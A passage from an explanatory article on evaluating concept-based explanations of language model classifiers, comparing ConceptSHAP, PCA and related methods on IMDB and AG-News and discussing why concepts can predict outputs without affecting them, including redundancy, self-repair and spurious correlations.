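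Recovery accuracy can also stay the same when many labels flip. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the classifier on 96 of 100 reviews. Removing a concept might make them disagree on three of those 96 and agree on three of the other four. The label-flip rate would be 6%, but recovery accuracy would still be 96%.

Another choice is which texts to average over. A concept that is active in 5% of texts and flips the label in 40% of those has a label-flip rate of 2% over the whole dataset. Le Bail and colleagues call this the global value, and it corresponds to the average treatment effect. The conditional value, which covers only the texts where the concept is active, is 40% and corresponds to the average treatment effect on the treated. Global values make rare concepts look unimportant even if they are decisive when they occur, while conditional values can make rare concepts look too important.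 A concept that decides the label of only three texts in a million could score 100%.

Zhao and colleagues report global values, which suits their question of how much a set of concepts contributes to a model's behaviour overall. Le Bail and colleagues found that ConceptSHAP's concepts were active in an average of 46% of film reviews for BERT, so a conditional value would be roughly twice the global one.

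### The experiments of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues used IMDB, the collection of film reviews, and AG-News, a set of short news articles on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). They explained four classifiers for each dataset:

- a small transformer with six layers, which they trained from scratch
- BERT, with further training on the task
- T5, a model that generates text, also with further training on the task
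- Llama-7B, a larger text generator, which received two solved examples in its prompt and no further training

For T5 and Llama, the probabilities of the label words were kept separate and those of all other words were summed as "Other". T5 has a vocabulary of 32,128 tokens, so a surrogate for it has many more outputs to get wrong than a surrogate for a classifier with two outputs.

Every explanation method had to find ten concepts in the penultimate layer. The baselines included ConceptSHAP, PCA, k-means and β-TCVAE, a network trained to compress hidden states into independent dimensions. The table gives each baseline's recovery accuracy with all ten concepts, followed by its accuracy change in percentage points.

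| Dataset and classifier | ConceptSHAP | PCA | K-means | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small transformer | 84.36% / 1.30 | 85.18% / 0.01 | 83.64% / 2.59 | 43.53% / 1.50 |
| IMDB, BERT | 95.84% / 0.06 | 96.68% / 0.02 | 98.69% / 0.97 | 93.86% / 4.05 |
| IMDB, T5 | 0.00% / 20.21 | 98.86% / 0.02 | 75.85% / 1.06 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| IMDB, Llama-7B | 18.83% / 1.60 | 95.15% / 0.03 | 15.31% / 0.00 | 20.56% / 0.15 |
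| AG-News, small transformer | 73.01% / 0.00 | 99.99% / 0.03 | 98.16% / 0.07 | 98.91% / 6.62 |
| AG-News, BERT | 93.46% / 4.44 | 99.79% / 0.01 | 86.83% / 7.15 | 92.30% / 5.32 |
| AG-News, T5 | 0.00% / 0.01 | 97.38% / 0.01 | 24.87% / 1.49 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| AG-News, Llama-7B | 17.01% / 2.83 | 85.41% / 0.03 | 37.00% / 0.02 | 1.27% / 0.01 |

The gap between predictive fit and impact is clearest for BERT on IMDB. ConceptSHAP's surrogate recovers 95.84% of the classifier's labels, but removing one of its concepts changes that figure by an average of only 0.06 percentage points, or six reviews in 10,000. For PCA, the figures are 96.68% and two reviews in 10,000.

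The two methods differ more in average impact, which is 0.050 for ConceptSHAP and 0.002 for PCA. Removing a ConceptSHAP concept shifted the surrogate's probabilities but barely changed the total number of labels that matched. Removing a PCA concept hardly affected even the probabilities. PCA is therefore the better example of concepts that predict the output but have little effect on it when removed one at a time.

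### Surrogates that failed

Inaccurate surrogates explain many of the other low values in the table. ConceptSHAP's surrogate agrees with Llama on only 18.83% of film reviews and with T5 on none. If a surrogate can't reproduce the classifier's labels, we learn almost nothing about the classifier by removing a concept from the surrogate.

Some failures are hard to spot from recovery accuracy alone. The k-means surrogate for T5 on IMDB recovers 75.85% of the labels, but Zhao and colleagues report that its recall is exactly 50%. Recall here is the share of texts with a given label that the surrogate gets right, averaged over the labels. A surrogate that gave every review the same label would also score 50%, because it would get all of one group right and none of the other. This surrogate therefore most likely gave every review T5's more common label, regardless of the concepts. On AG-News, which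 has four labels, its recall is exactly 25%, as one would expect if it always gave the same label.

The entry for ConceptSHAP with T5 on IMDB is odd in another way, because it combines a recovery accuracy of 0.00% with an accuracy change of 20.21 points. This is arithmetically possible if removing concepts made the surrogate better. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, reported the same accuracy change but a recovery accuracy of 60.20%. One of the two recovery figures may be a mistake, or the researchers may have recalculated the recovery accuracy but not the accuracy change. Both versions report an average impact of 0.000, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-point change in accuracy. This entry is too uncertain to support a conclusion in either direction.

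If we keep only the surrogates with a recovery accuracy of at least 80%, 18 of the 32 combinations of method, classifier and dataset remain. Accuracy changes by less than 1 point in 11 of them, eight of which use PCA. In the other seven, the change ranges from 1.30 to 7.15 points. The highest values include 7.15 for k-means and 4.44 for ConceptSHAP, both with BERT on AG-News. In the published results, PCA's concepts therefore have almost no impact for any of the eight pairs of classifier and dataset, while the evidence on the other methods is mixed.

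The averages also hide differences between concepts. For BERT on AG-News, ConceptSHAP's ten concepts have an average impact of 0.025, or about 0.25 in total. Zhao and colleagues show that one concept, with keywords such as "apple", "NASA" and "Microsoft", had an impact of 0.134, more than half of that total. The weakest, whose keywords included "one", "two", "new" and "first", had an impact of 0.000. A user given all ten concepts would have at least one that affects the predictions, but could not tell which without the impact scores.

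### A repeat with more models

Le Bail and colleagues ran a better test of ConceptSHAP, because their surrogates worked. They applied the method to seven language models and four datasets with 20 concepts each. Two of the datasets consist of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for sentiment. The table shows the range over the seven models. The label-flip rate is averaged over concepts and calculated only on texts where the concept was active.

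| Dataset | Number of labels | Recovery accuracy | Conditional label-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 93.3–99.8% | 0.0–3.3% |
| Offensive tweets | 2 | 82.7–97.8% | 0.0–1.0% |
| Tweet sentiment | 3 | 81.4–95.2% | 1.1–11.8% |
| AG-News | 4 | 88.7–99.8% | 0.8–13.3% |

On IMDB, three of the seven models had a label-flip rate of 0.00%, although the surrogates recovered more than 99% of the models' labels. This is stronger evidence than the BERT result of Zhao and colleagues, because broken and restored agreements can't cancel out in a label-flip rate, and the conditional average excludes texts without the concept, which would dilute the effect.

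The result is again different on AG-News, where removing a single active concept flipped 13.3% of the labels for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The rates are lower on the two datasets with two labels than on the two with more, but four datasets are too few to tell whether the number of labels is the reason. Impact evidently depends on the task and the model as well as the method.

These results also suggest that ConceptSHAP's failures with T5 and Llama may be partly due to its threshold. Zhao and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.3, the value Yeh and colleagues had used for text, but used 0.1 for their own method. Le Bail and colleagues started at 0.3 and lowered the threshold whenever the surrogate recovered too few labels. Their surrogate for Llama 3.1 8B recovered 94.5% of the labels on IMDB. They also used different models and twice as many concepts, so the threshold may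 not fully explain the difference. But because ConceptSHAP can work with other settings, its failures don't show that large models lack such concepts.

High recovery accuracy can also be misleading. Kumar and Ahuja gave ConceptSHAP's kind of surrogate, which has a trainable decoder, random concepts for an image classifier. It still reproduced the classifier's top choice 97.6% of the time. When they replaced the random concepts with the directions that the classifier's last layer uses, it did so only 9.0% of the time. Whatever caused this reversal, a trained decoder can evidently reach a high score with meaningless directions, so it would not be surprising if removing one had little effect.

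All of these experiments used fairly old and small models. BERT and T5 appeared between 2018 and 2020, and the largest model in either study has eight billion parameters. The results show that high predictive fit and low impact can occur together, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in the much larger models of 2026.

### Adding concepts back

Zhao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They ranked the ten concepts by importance, kept the top concept's score and set the other nine to zero. Then they restored the nine scores one by one and recorded the recovery accuracy at each step. They argue that recovery should improve gradually if every concept matters, and that if a single concept is enough to reach the maximum, the rest contribute little.

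The results for T5 on AG-News include HI-Concept, a version of ConceptSHAP that Zhao and colleagues trained to give its concepts more impact:

| Method | 1 concept | 5 concepts | 6 concepts | 7 concepts | 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| K-means | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β-TCVAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
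| HI-Concept | 0 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The lines for ConceptSHAP, β-TCVAE and k-means are flat because their surrogates failed, so we can't use those lines to judge how important individual concepts are. Only the surrogates for PCA and HI-Concept worked.

Zhao and colleagues write that HI-Concept is the only method to improve gradually for all four classifiers, but the improvement is not very gradual for T5. The top five concepts together recover no labels, the sixth and seventh bring recovery to its maximum in two jumps, and the last three add nothing. A surrogate that always predicted the same topic would be right about 25% of the time, so zero recovery means that the surrogate's output was systematically wrong, perhaps because it favoured "Other". The decoder may have learned to work with all ten scores and produce unusable hidden states when most of them are zero. In that case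 the curve partly measures how well the decoder handles unfamiliar inputs.

PCA's first concept is enough to recover nearly all the labels by itself, but it makes almost no difference when the other nine are present. With the other nine scores set to zero, it recovers 97.4% of the labels. The published curve starts at one concept, but with all ten scores at zero the decoder would receive the same input for every article and could recover no more than about 25%. On that reasoning, restoring the first concept raises the surrogate's recovery by at least about 72 points. Yet PCA's accuracy change on the same task is only 0.01 points. Because that figure is an average over ten concepts, removing the first one while the other nine stay in place can lower recovery by no more than about 0.15 points.

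## Why can a concept predict the output without changing it?

Zhao and colleagues draw their ice cream comparison as a small causal graph:

X → Z → Y

X → E

X is the text and Y is the model's output. Z stands for the features of the hidden state that the model uses to produce the output, and E for those it doesn't use. Z corresponds to the ultraviolet light and E to the ice cream sales.

Erasing a concept that belongs to E from the hidden state leaves the output unchanged, but an unchanged output doesn't prove that the concept belongs to E. For example, the surrogate for T5 on AG-News clearly responds to PCA's first concept, so that concept's low impact needs another explanation.

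### A feature the model never uses

To see what the graph does explain, suppose a model's hidden state has only two entries, z and e. Across texts, each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.99. The upper layers never use e, and they label a text "positive" if z is above zero and "negative" otherwise.

For two such variables with correlation ρ, the probability that they have the same sign is

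1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This equals 1/2 when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For ρ = 0.99 it is 0.955, so the sign of e agrees with the model's label on 95.5% of texts.

This calculation of completeness assumes that the true labels are the same as the model's, and it leaves out ConceptSHAP's threshold and rescaling. Completeness is 1 for z alone and for both features together. For e alone, it is (0.955 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.910. Feature e therefore adds 0.910 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.455. The value for z is the average of 1 and 0.090, or 0.545, so e gets almost half of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

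The regulariser in ConceptSHAP would not prevent this, because it penalises concepts whose directions are similar, and the directions of z and e, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. In their animal experiment, Yeh and colleagues removed duplicates by looking for pairs of directions with an inner product above 0.95. That check would also miss z and e, whose inner product is 0 even though their scores are almost interchangeable.

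What happens when we remove a feature depends on where we remove it:

| Removal | Agreement with the model's labels before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| e from the hidden state | 100% | 100% |
| z from the hidden state | 100% | 50% |
| e from a surrogate built on e alone | 95.5% | 50% |
| e from a surrogate that averages z and e | 97.7% | 100% |
| z from a surrogate that averages z and e | 97.7% | 95.5% |

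The third row shows how an unused feature can have a high impact. A decoder given only the score for e does best by writing that score into the first entry of the rebuilt hidden state, where the upper layers read z. If we set the score to zero, the decoder produces the same hidden state for every text, and the surrogate gives every text the same label. The decoder has created a path from e to the output that the original model doesn't have.

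In the last two rows, the decoder fills the first entry with the average of the two scores. A fully trained decoder would copy z instead, but training can stop at an imperfect solution like this one. With this average, removing e improves the agreement by about 2.3 points, and removing z reduces it by the same amount. The accuracy change is an absolute value, so it would be the same for the feature the model uses and the feature it doesn't.

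Zhao and colleagues took the images of shapes that Yeh and colleagues had designed and linked each of the five relevant shapes to an irrelevant one, and that one to another. Linked shapes were both present or both absent with probability p, so the correlation between two directly linked shapes was 0 for p = 0.5, 0.3 for p = 0.65 and 0.5 for p = 0.75. If stronger correlations led ConceptSHAP to choose more low-impact concepts, the average impact of its concepts should fall as p rises. It fell from 0.070 at p = 0.5 to 0.038 at p = 0.65, but rose to 0.069 at p = 0.75.

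These figures don't support the prediction, but they are weak evidence against the graph. The researchers used a single random seed and a different classifier for each value of p, so the dip in the middle may be noise. They also removed the concepts from the surrogate, where a correlated but unused feature can have as much impact as any other.

### What the last layer uses

The division into used and unused features is exact in one common case. Suppose the concepts come from the last hidden state before a linear layer, which computes a number called a logit for each label. With two labels, the probability depends only on the difference L between the logits:

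L = w · Φ(x) + b, and P = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

Here w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. If we erase a direction c of length 1 from the hidden state, L changes by

−(Φ(x) · c)(c · w)

The first factor is the text's concept score, and the second measures how strongly the layer responds to the concept's direction. If c is perpendicular to w, erasing the concept has no effect on any text, however well its score predicts the label. A hidden state with 768 entries has 767 independent directions perpendicular to w. With four labels, the prediction depends on three differences between logits, which leaves 765 unused directions just before the output. Earlier layers usually don't divide so cleanly into used and unused directions, because the layers after them can respond to a direction on some texts and not on others.

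Even if c · w tells us whether the layer uses a concept, large weights may not lead us to meaningful concepts. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear models to read mental states from brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) examined which of these models can be interpreted in terms of brain processes. They give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates to decide where to remove tissue. The weights that best predict a mental state may not show her where the function originates.

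A decoder can give a large weight to a sensor that records none of the signal. In an invented example, sensor 1 records a brain signal plus independent interference, s + n, and sensor 2 records only the interference, n. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. They are equal in size, although no brain signal reaches sensor 2. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the same effect in real decoders, which can give weight to sources without any relevant signal just "to cancel out correlated noise".

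To find out where the signal appears, one converts the weights w into a pattern a:

a = Σw / (variance of the recovered signal)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of sensors varies together. In the example, sensor 1 has variance 2, sensor 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern is (2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal only in sensor 1.

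For the earlier model with features z and e, the weights are (1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0.99). Here the pattern is misleading instead of the weights, because its value for e is almost as large as its value for z. The cases differ because the surgeon wants to understand the brain, and the weights belong to a tool built to read it. In a language model, the last layer's weights are part of the system we want to understand, so they show directly what that layer uses. The pattern shows only what varies with the output, which is closer to predictive fit.

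The sensors also show the reverse of the "weather" case, in which a concept changes the output without predicting it. Suppose a model's hidden state consisted of the two recordings and its label were the sign of their difference. Sensor 2 alone would predict the label no better than chance. Yet setting it to zero would leave the model with s + n, whose sign differs from that of s a quarter of the time, so a quarter of the labels would change. A search that tests how well each concept predicts the label on its own would therefore reject a concept that affects the output. ConceptSHAP does better here because it scores sets of concepts. It would give sensor 2 a value of 0.25 and sensor 1 a value of 0.75.

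### When several concepts share the work

A model can also use a concept whose removal has almost no effect. Suppose that the logit difference for a review is 6 in favour of "negative", which corresponds to a probability of 0.9975. The model computes it by adding equal contributions from n concepts. If we erase one of them, the logit difference falls by 6/n:

| Number of concepts | Logit difference after removing one | Probability of "negative" | Fall in probability |
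|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4975 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.992 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.9955 | 0.0020 |

With two or more concepts, removing one never flips the label. With ten, we could remove nine and the model would still give "negative" a probability of about 0.65. The impacts of removing each of the ten concepts separately add up to 0.02, but removing all ten together lowers the probability by almost 0.5.

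The impact is so small because of redundancy and saturation. Each concept supplies only a tenth of the total logit difference, so its impact would be about 0.05 if the probability fell in proportion to that difference. The actual impact is about 25 times smaller, because the curve that turns logits into probabilities is nearly flat at high values.

Saturation also makes a concept's impact depend on the rest of the review. If a complaint about directing contributes 2 to a total logit difference of 6, removing it lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.998 to 0.982. If the total is 1, removing the same complaint lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and flips the label. The model uses the complaint the same way both times, but the impact is about 30 times larger in the second review. All of a classifier's concepts can therefore look unimportant when its predictions are confident.

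*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects such cases to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Under the counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Experiments that remove one part of a network at a time rely on the same counterfactual test.

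Mueller argues that networks could have the same problem if two components activate a third so strongly that it barely responds to further input. For example, one component might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both might activate a component that predicts country names. Removing either one may then have very little effect on texts that contain both kinds of terms. More varied texts would help to separate their effects, because some would activate only one of the two.

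We don't know how often this happens. Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expects that causes usually add up, so researchers can measure the effect of each one. The ten concepts add up in this way. Removing one hardly changes the probability, but it lowers the logit difference from 6 to 5.4, which is easy to detect. Studies that report only probabilities and labels may therefore miss effects that would be clear from the logits.

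Besides removing a component where it is active, Mueller recommends artificially activating it where it is absent. With none of the ten concepts present, the logit difference is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Adding one concept raises the probability to 0.65, a change about 70 times as large as the one from removing it when all ten are present. Adding the unused feature e from the earlier example would not change the probability. Together, the two tests can therefore distinguish a redundant concept from an unused one, which look the same under removal alone.

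Researchers can also remove concepts in groups. Testing every group quickly becomes impractical for individual neurons, so Mueller suggests approximate searches. But ten concepts have only 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, so researchers could test every combination. With 20 concepts, they could still test all 190 pairs.

PCA's results for T5 on AG-News fit this explanation. If the first concept alone and the other nine together each carry enough information to determine the topic, the surrogate gives the right label with either group. This is possible even though PCA's scores are uncorrelated. For example, suppose the average scores of four topics are −3, −1, 1 and 3 on one concept and −1, 3, −3 and 1 on another. The correlation between the two sets of averages is zero, but either set is enough to tell the topics apart. We don't know whether the actual scores look like this. Removing the ten concepts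 in various combinations would be the way to find out.

### When later layers make up for the loss

In a language model with many layers, removing a concept often changes how the rest of the model works, contrary to what we have assumed so far.

A layer's two main parts are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's hidden state. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a model with seven billion parameters completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's attention output with its output on other prompts, then measured how strongly each later layer pushed towards the token the model had originally preferred.

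In their examples, a later attention layer raised the preferred token's logit more after the removal. Some late MLPs normally lower that logit, and they now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a part that contributed 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in output when we alter the component and hold all later parts at their original values. The total effect is the change when the later parts can respond. Definitions of causal influence that hold "everything else" fixed are ambiguous about whether that includes the later parts. A test that removes a concept and runs the remaining layers measures the total effect, so it can give a low result for a component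 with a large direct effect.

A toy model from the same work shows two ways in which this can happen. Let an input u set a component x, so that x = u, and let the output be y = x + f(x, u), where f is the response of the later layers:

- Erasure: f = −x. The later layers always cancel x, so y is 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. Normally x produces the output, but the later layers replace it if it is missing, so y is always u.

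Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, so the impact of x is zero in both. But x never contributes to the output in the first case, while in the second it produces the whole output unless someone interferes.

Self-repair resembles a version of the rock story in which Suzy's rock hits the bottle just before Billy's would have. Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller writes that ordinary removal would reveal the first cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, removing the first cause would change nothing. The backup was imperfect in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, so removing a component still had some effect.

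Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. It occurred in models of several families and sizes, and on general text as well as factual prompts. But the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. The later parts of the model sometimes restored very little and sometimes more than made up for the loss, so that the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

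Part of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the hidden state, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose one head contributes (1, 0) to a hidden state of (4, 3), and the logit depends on the first entry. The length is 5, so the rescaled first entry is 0.8. Without the head, the hidden state is (3, 3). Dividing by 5 would give a first entry of 0.6. But the new length is 4.24, so the first entry is actually 0.71. The rescaling makes up for more than half of the drop, even though no other component has changed.

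Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide. They examined one head in a small model on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with zeros shortened the hidden state for all of these tokens, and replacing it with the head's output from another text did so for 91% of them. They warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no text would produce.

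Erasing a concept's direction has the same side effect, because it shortens the hidden state whenever the concept score isn't zero. In the earlier "acting" example, erasing the direction changes the hidden state from (3, 1) to (0.6, −0.8) and its length from 3.16 to 1. If a later step divides the hidden state by its length, what remains will be more than three times as large as it would be if divided by the original length. An experimenter can avoid this by dividing by the original length instead.

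Even without outside interference, a layer in a language model can also partly cancel what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the hidden state, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not usually oppose each other.

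Patrawala and colleagues examined how each layer responds to small changes in its input. They found that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens a smaller group. They suggest that one layer produces candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a concept that is easy to detect in a hidden state may be a candidate that the next layer is about to remove. This would be an example of erasure in a real model, although the researchers did not test it with named concepts such as "acting".

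These effects probably don't explain the low impact that Zhao and colleagues measured. They took their concepts from the penultimate layer, which leaves few later parts of the model to compensate, and the cancellation between neighbouring layers is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model. Rescaling could still contribute if it comes after the point where the concept is removed. Compensation is more of a concern for concepts from the middle of a model.

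### Concepts that matter only along the way

A concept can influence later features of a model without influencing its output, even when those features do influence the output. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducks because of the boulder, and he survives because he ducks. But he doesn't survive because of the boulder, since he would also have survived without it.

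Mueller also gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had looked for the features that help it continue a numbered list after 1, 2 and 3. They found one that recognises sequences, but not how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search, looking for effects on that feature's activity instead of on the predicted token. He found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to series of numbers, and then to increasing series. The earlier researchers had missed these intermediate steps because they kept only features that affected the prediction.

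Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. The effect on the output matters if a user wants to know how the label would change without a certain concept. Explaining how the model arrives at the label also requires the intermediate features, including some that have little effect of their own.

### Telling the causes apart

A low average impact can also mean that a concept is rare or that the surrogate has failed. With so many possible causes, deleting every low-impact concept is risky. Zhao and colleagues delete such concepts after training HI-Concept, because a user who asks for 200 concepts in a film-review dataset with two labels will mostly get noise. In the example with ten equal contributions, a cutoff of 0.01 would delete all ten concepts and reduce the probability from 0.9975 to 0.5. But they report that their surrogates recovered the model's predictions at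 least as well after the deletion as before. Since this tests removing the concepts together, it suggests that they were dispensable as a group, at least in the surrogate.

The following checks help separate the causes. The first two can mislead if the removal produces an unnatural hidden state, and reading the weights is straightforward only when a linear layer directly follows the concepts.

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
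|---|---|---|
| Erase the concept from the real hidden state | The output stays the same, although removal from the surrogate changes it | The decoder created the impact |
| Remove several concepts together | The change is much larger than the single impacts suggest | Redundancy or saturation |
| Refit the decoder without the concept | Recovery accuracy returns to its earlier level | The other scores carry the same information, whether or not the model uses it |
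| Compare logits as well as probabilities | The logits change but the probabilities barely do | Saturation |
| Average only over texts where the concept is active | The impact is high on these texts and low overall | The concept is rare |
| Read the output layer's weights | The concept's direction is perpendicular to all the differences between the labels' weights | The layer doesn't use the concept |
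| Hold later layers at their original values during the removal | The effect is larger than when they can respond | Later layers compensate |
| Test the surrogate with all its concepts | It reproduces few labels or gives every text the same one | The surrogate has failed, so its impact figures say little about the model |

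## What do spurious correlations in text add to the problem?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effect of some concepts on predictions partly to language itself. They argue that language models contain many spurious correlations, which they define as features that are "useful for training but not causal". A method that looks for correlations will then often produce explanations that are only correlated with the output.

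This argument confuses having no effect on the true label with having no effect on the model's output. An explanation is only correlational if what it names doesn't affect the output. But a feature that is useful in training can affect the output even if it doesn't affect the true label, and if it does, a good explanation has to mention it.

### Shortcuts, companions and unused information

It helps to separate three cases.

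A shortcut is a feature that affects the model's output but not the true label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Changing the name in the review from "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" changes the prediction, although the reviewer liked the film just as much.

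A companion is a feature that occurs alongside a feature the model uses but has no effect of its own on the prediction. For example, "hot" in "hot mess" is a companion if the model responds only to "mess".

Unused information is present in the hidden state but plays no part in the task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied a classifier that detects whether a tweet mentions another user. They point out that its hidden state might also carry information about the tweet author's gender without the model using it. Unlike a companion, unused information doesn't have to predict the output.

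| Case | Example | Does changing it change the true label? | Does changing it change the output? | Does it predict the output? | Should an explanation name it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | "Adam Sandler" in a film review | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Companion | "hot" in "hot mess" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unused information | The author's gender, in a classifier that detects mentions | No | No | Not necessarily | No |

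A search for concepts that predict the output can't distinguish "Adam Sandler" from "hot", and a reader's common sense can't either. Both look like bad reasons for calling a film good or bad, so a reader might reject both as explanations and miss a real flaw in the model. We also have to test each model separately, because a word that only correlates with one classifier's predictions can be a shortcut that another classifier uses.

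### Why almost every word predicts something

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the idea that no single word should settle the label. "Amazing" usually praises a film, but it can also follow a "not" or be sarcastic. They define a competency problem as a task in which every single feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a word, leaves the label undecided. With two labels, this means

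P(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every i.

By this standard any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and praise.

Real datasets don't meet the standard, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of data collection to explain why. A person draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever an example contains the word xᵢ and has the label 0, she throws it away with probability rᵢ and draws again. All the examples that combine the word with label 1 survive, but only a fraction 1 − rᵢ of those that combine it with label 0. Among the surviving examples with the word, the share with label 1 is therefore

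1 / (2 − rᵢ).

If she rejects one in ten, the share is 52.6%. If she rejects half, it is 66.7%.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 50%. It only makes the bias easier to detect. The usual test statistic is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n),

where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of times the word occurs. For a share of 52.6%, z is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences, which is indistinguishable from chance. After 10,000 occurrences it is about 5, which chance would almost never produce. A large dataset therefore contains more words with a detectable link to the label than a small one.

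Gardner and colleagues applied a three-label version of this test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Each pair's label records whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, a very large number were correlated with a label. These included ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which were correlated with "neutral", and "there" and "near", which were correlated with "entailment".

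Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* against treating all these correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

He shows how such correlations arise with a small grammar. Each sentence names a food, then has a verb with or without a negation, then an adjective. Three numbers control how often the parts occur together:

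- α is the strength of the link between food and sentiment. A sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, and one about sushi with probability (1 − α)/2.
- β₊ is the share of positive sentences without a negation, such as "was delicious" as opposed to "wasn't disappointing".
- β₋ is the share of negative sentences without a negation, such as "was disappointing" as opposed to "wasn't delicious".

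Suppose, to pick some numbers, that α is 0.6, β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.8.

| Part of the sentence | Share of positive sentences with it | Share of negative sentences with it | Does changing it change the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pizza" instead of "sushi" | 80% | 20% | No |
| No negation | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| Positive adjective | 90% | 20% | Yes |

Only the adjective and the negation affect the sentiment here, but "pizza" predicts it nearly as well as the adjective and much better than the negation. Ranking the three by predictive fit would therefore put "pizza" second.

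Conversely, if α is 0 and both β₊ and β₋ are 0.5, none of the three parts predicts the sentiment on its own, but adding a "not" or changing the adjective still reverses it. Yeh and colleagues used this XOR arrangement to argue for scoring concepts in sets.

Every word is uninformative only if all three numbers take exactly these values, and a larger grammar would add more conditions. Eisenstein concludes that such a balance is extremely rare, so nearly every word will be correlated with the label. We therefore need to know something about the task to tell which correlations matter. For example, we know that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on the actors' names, even if some actors tend to appear in better films.

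This helps explain why concept searches find so many candidates. If nearly every word predicts the label to some extent, so do most directions that track groups of words, and a decoder can use any of them.

### Which correlations does a model use?

To find out whether a correlation in the data has become a shortcut in a model, we have to change the text and run the model again. Veitch and colleagues give a formal version of this test. Let Z be the feature we want to change, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

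f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This condition concerns the predicted label, but our sense of what should matter concerns the true label. A model has a shortcut when changing Z can change its prediction but never changes the true label.

Veitch and colleagues describe two ways a feature can become associated with a label it doesn't affect. One is confounding. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews may be quicker to click "helpful", so positive reviews get more helpful votes. The other is selection. A dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high ratings in that dataset.

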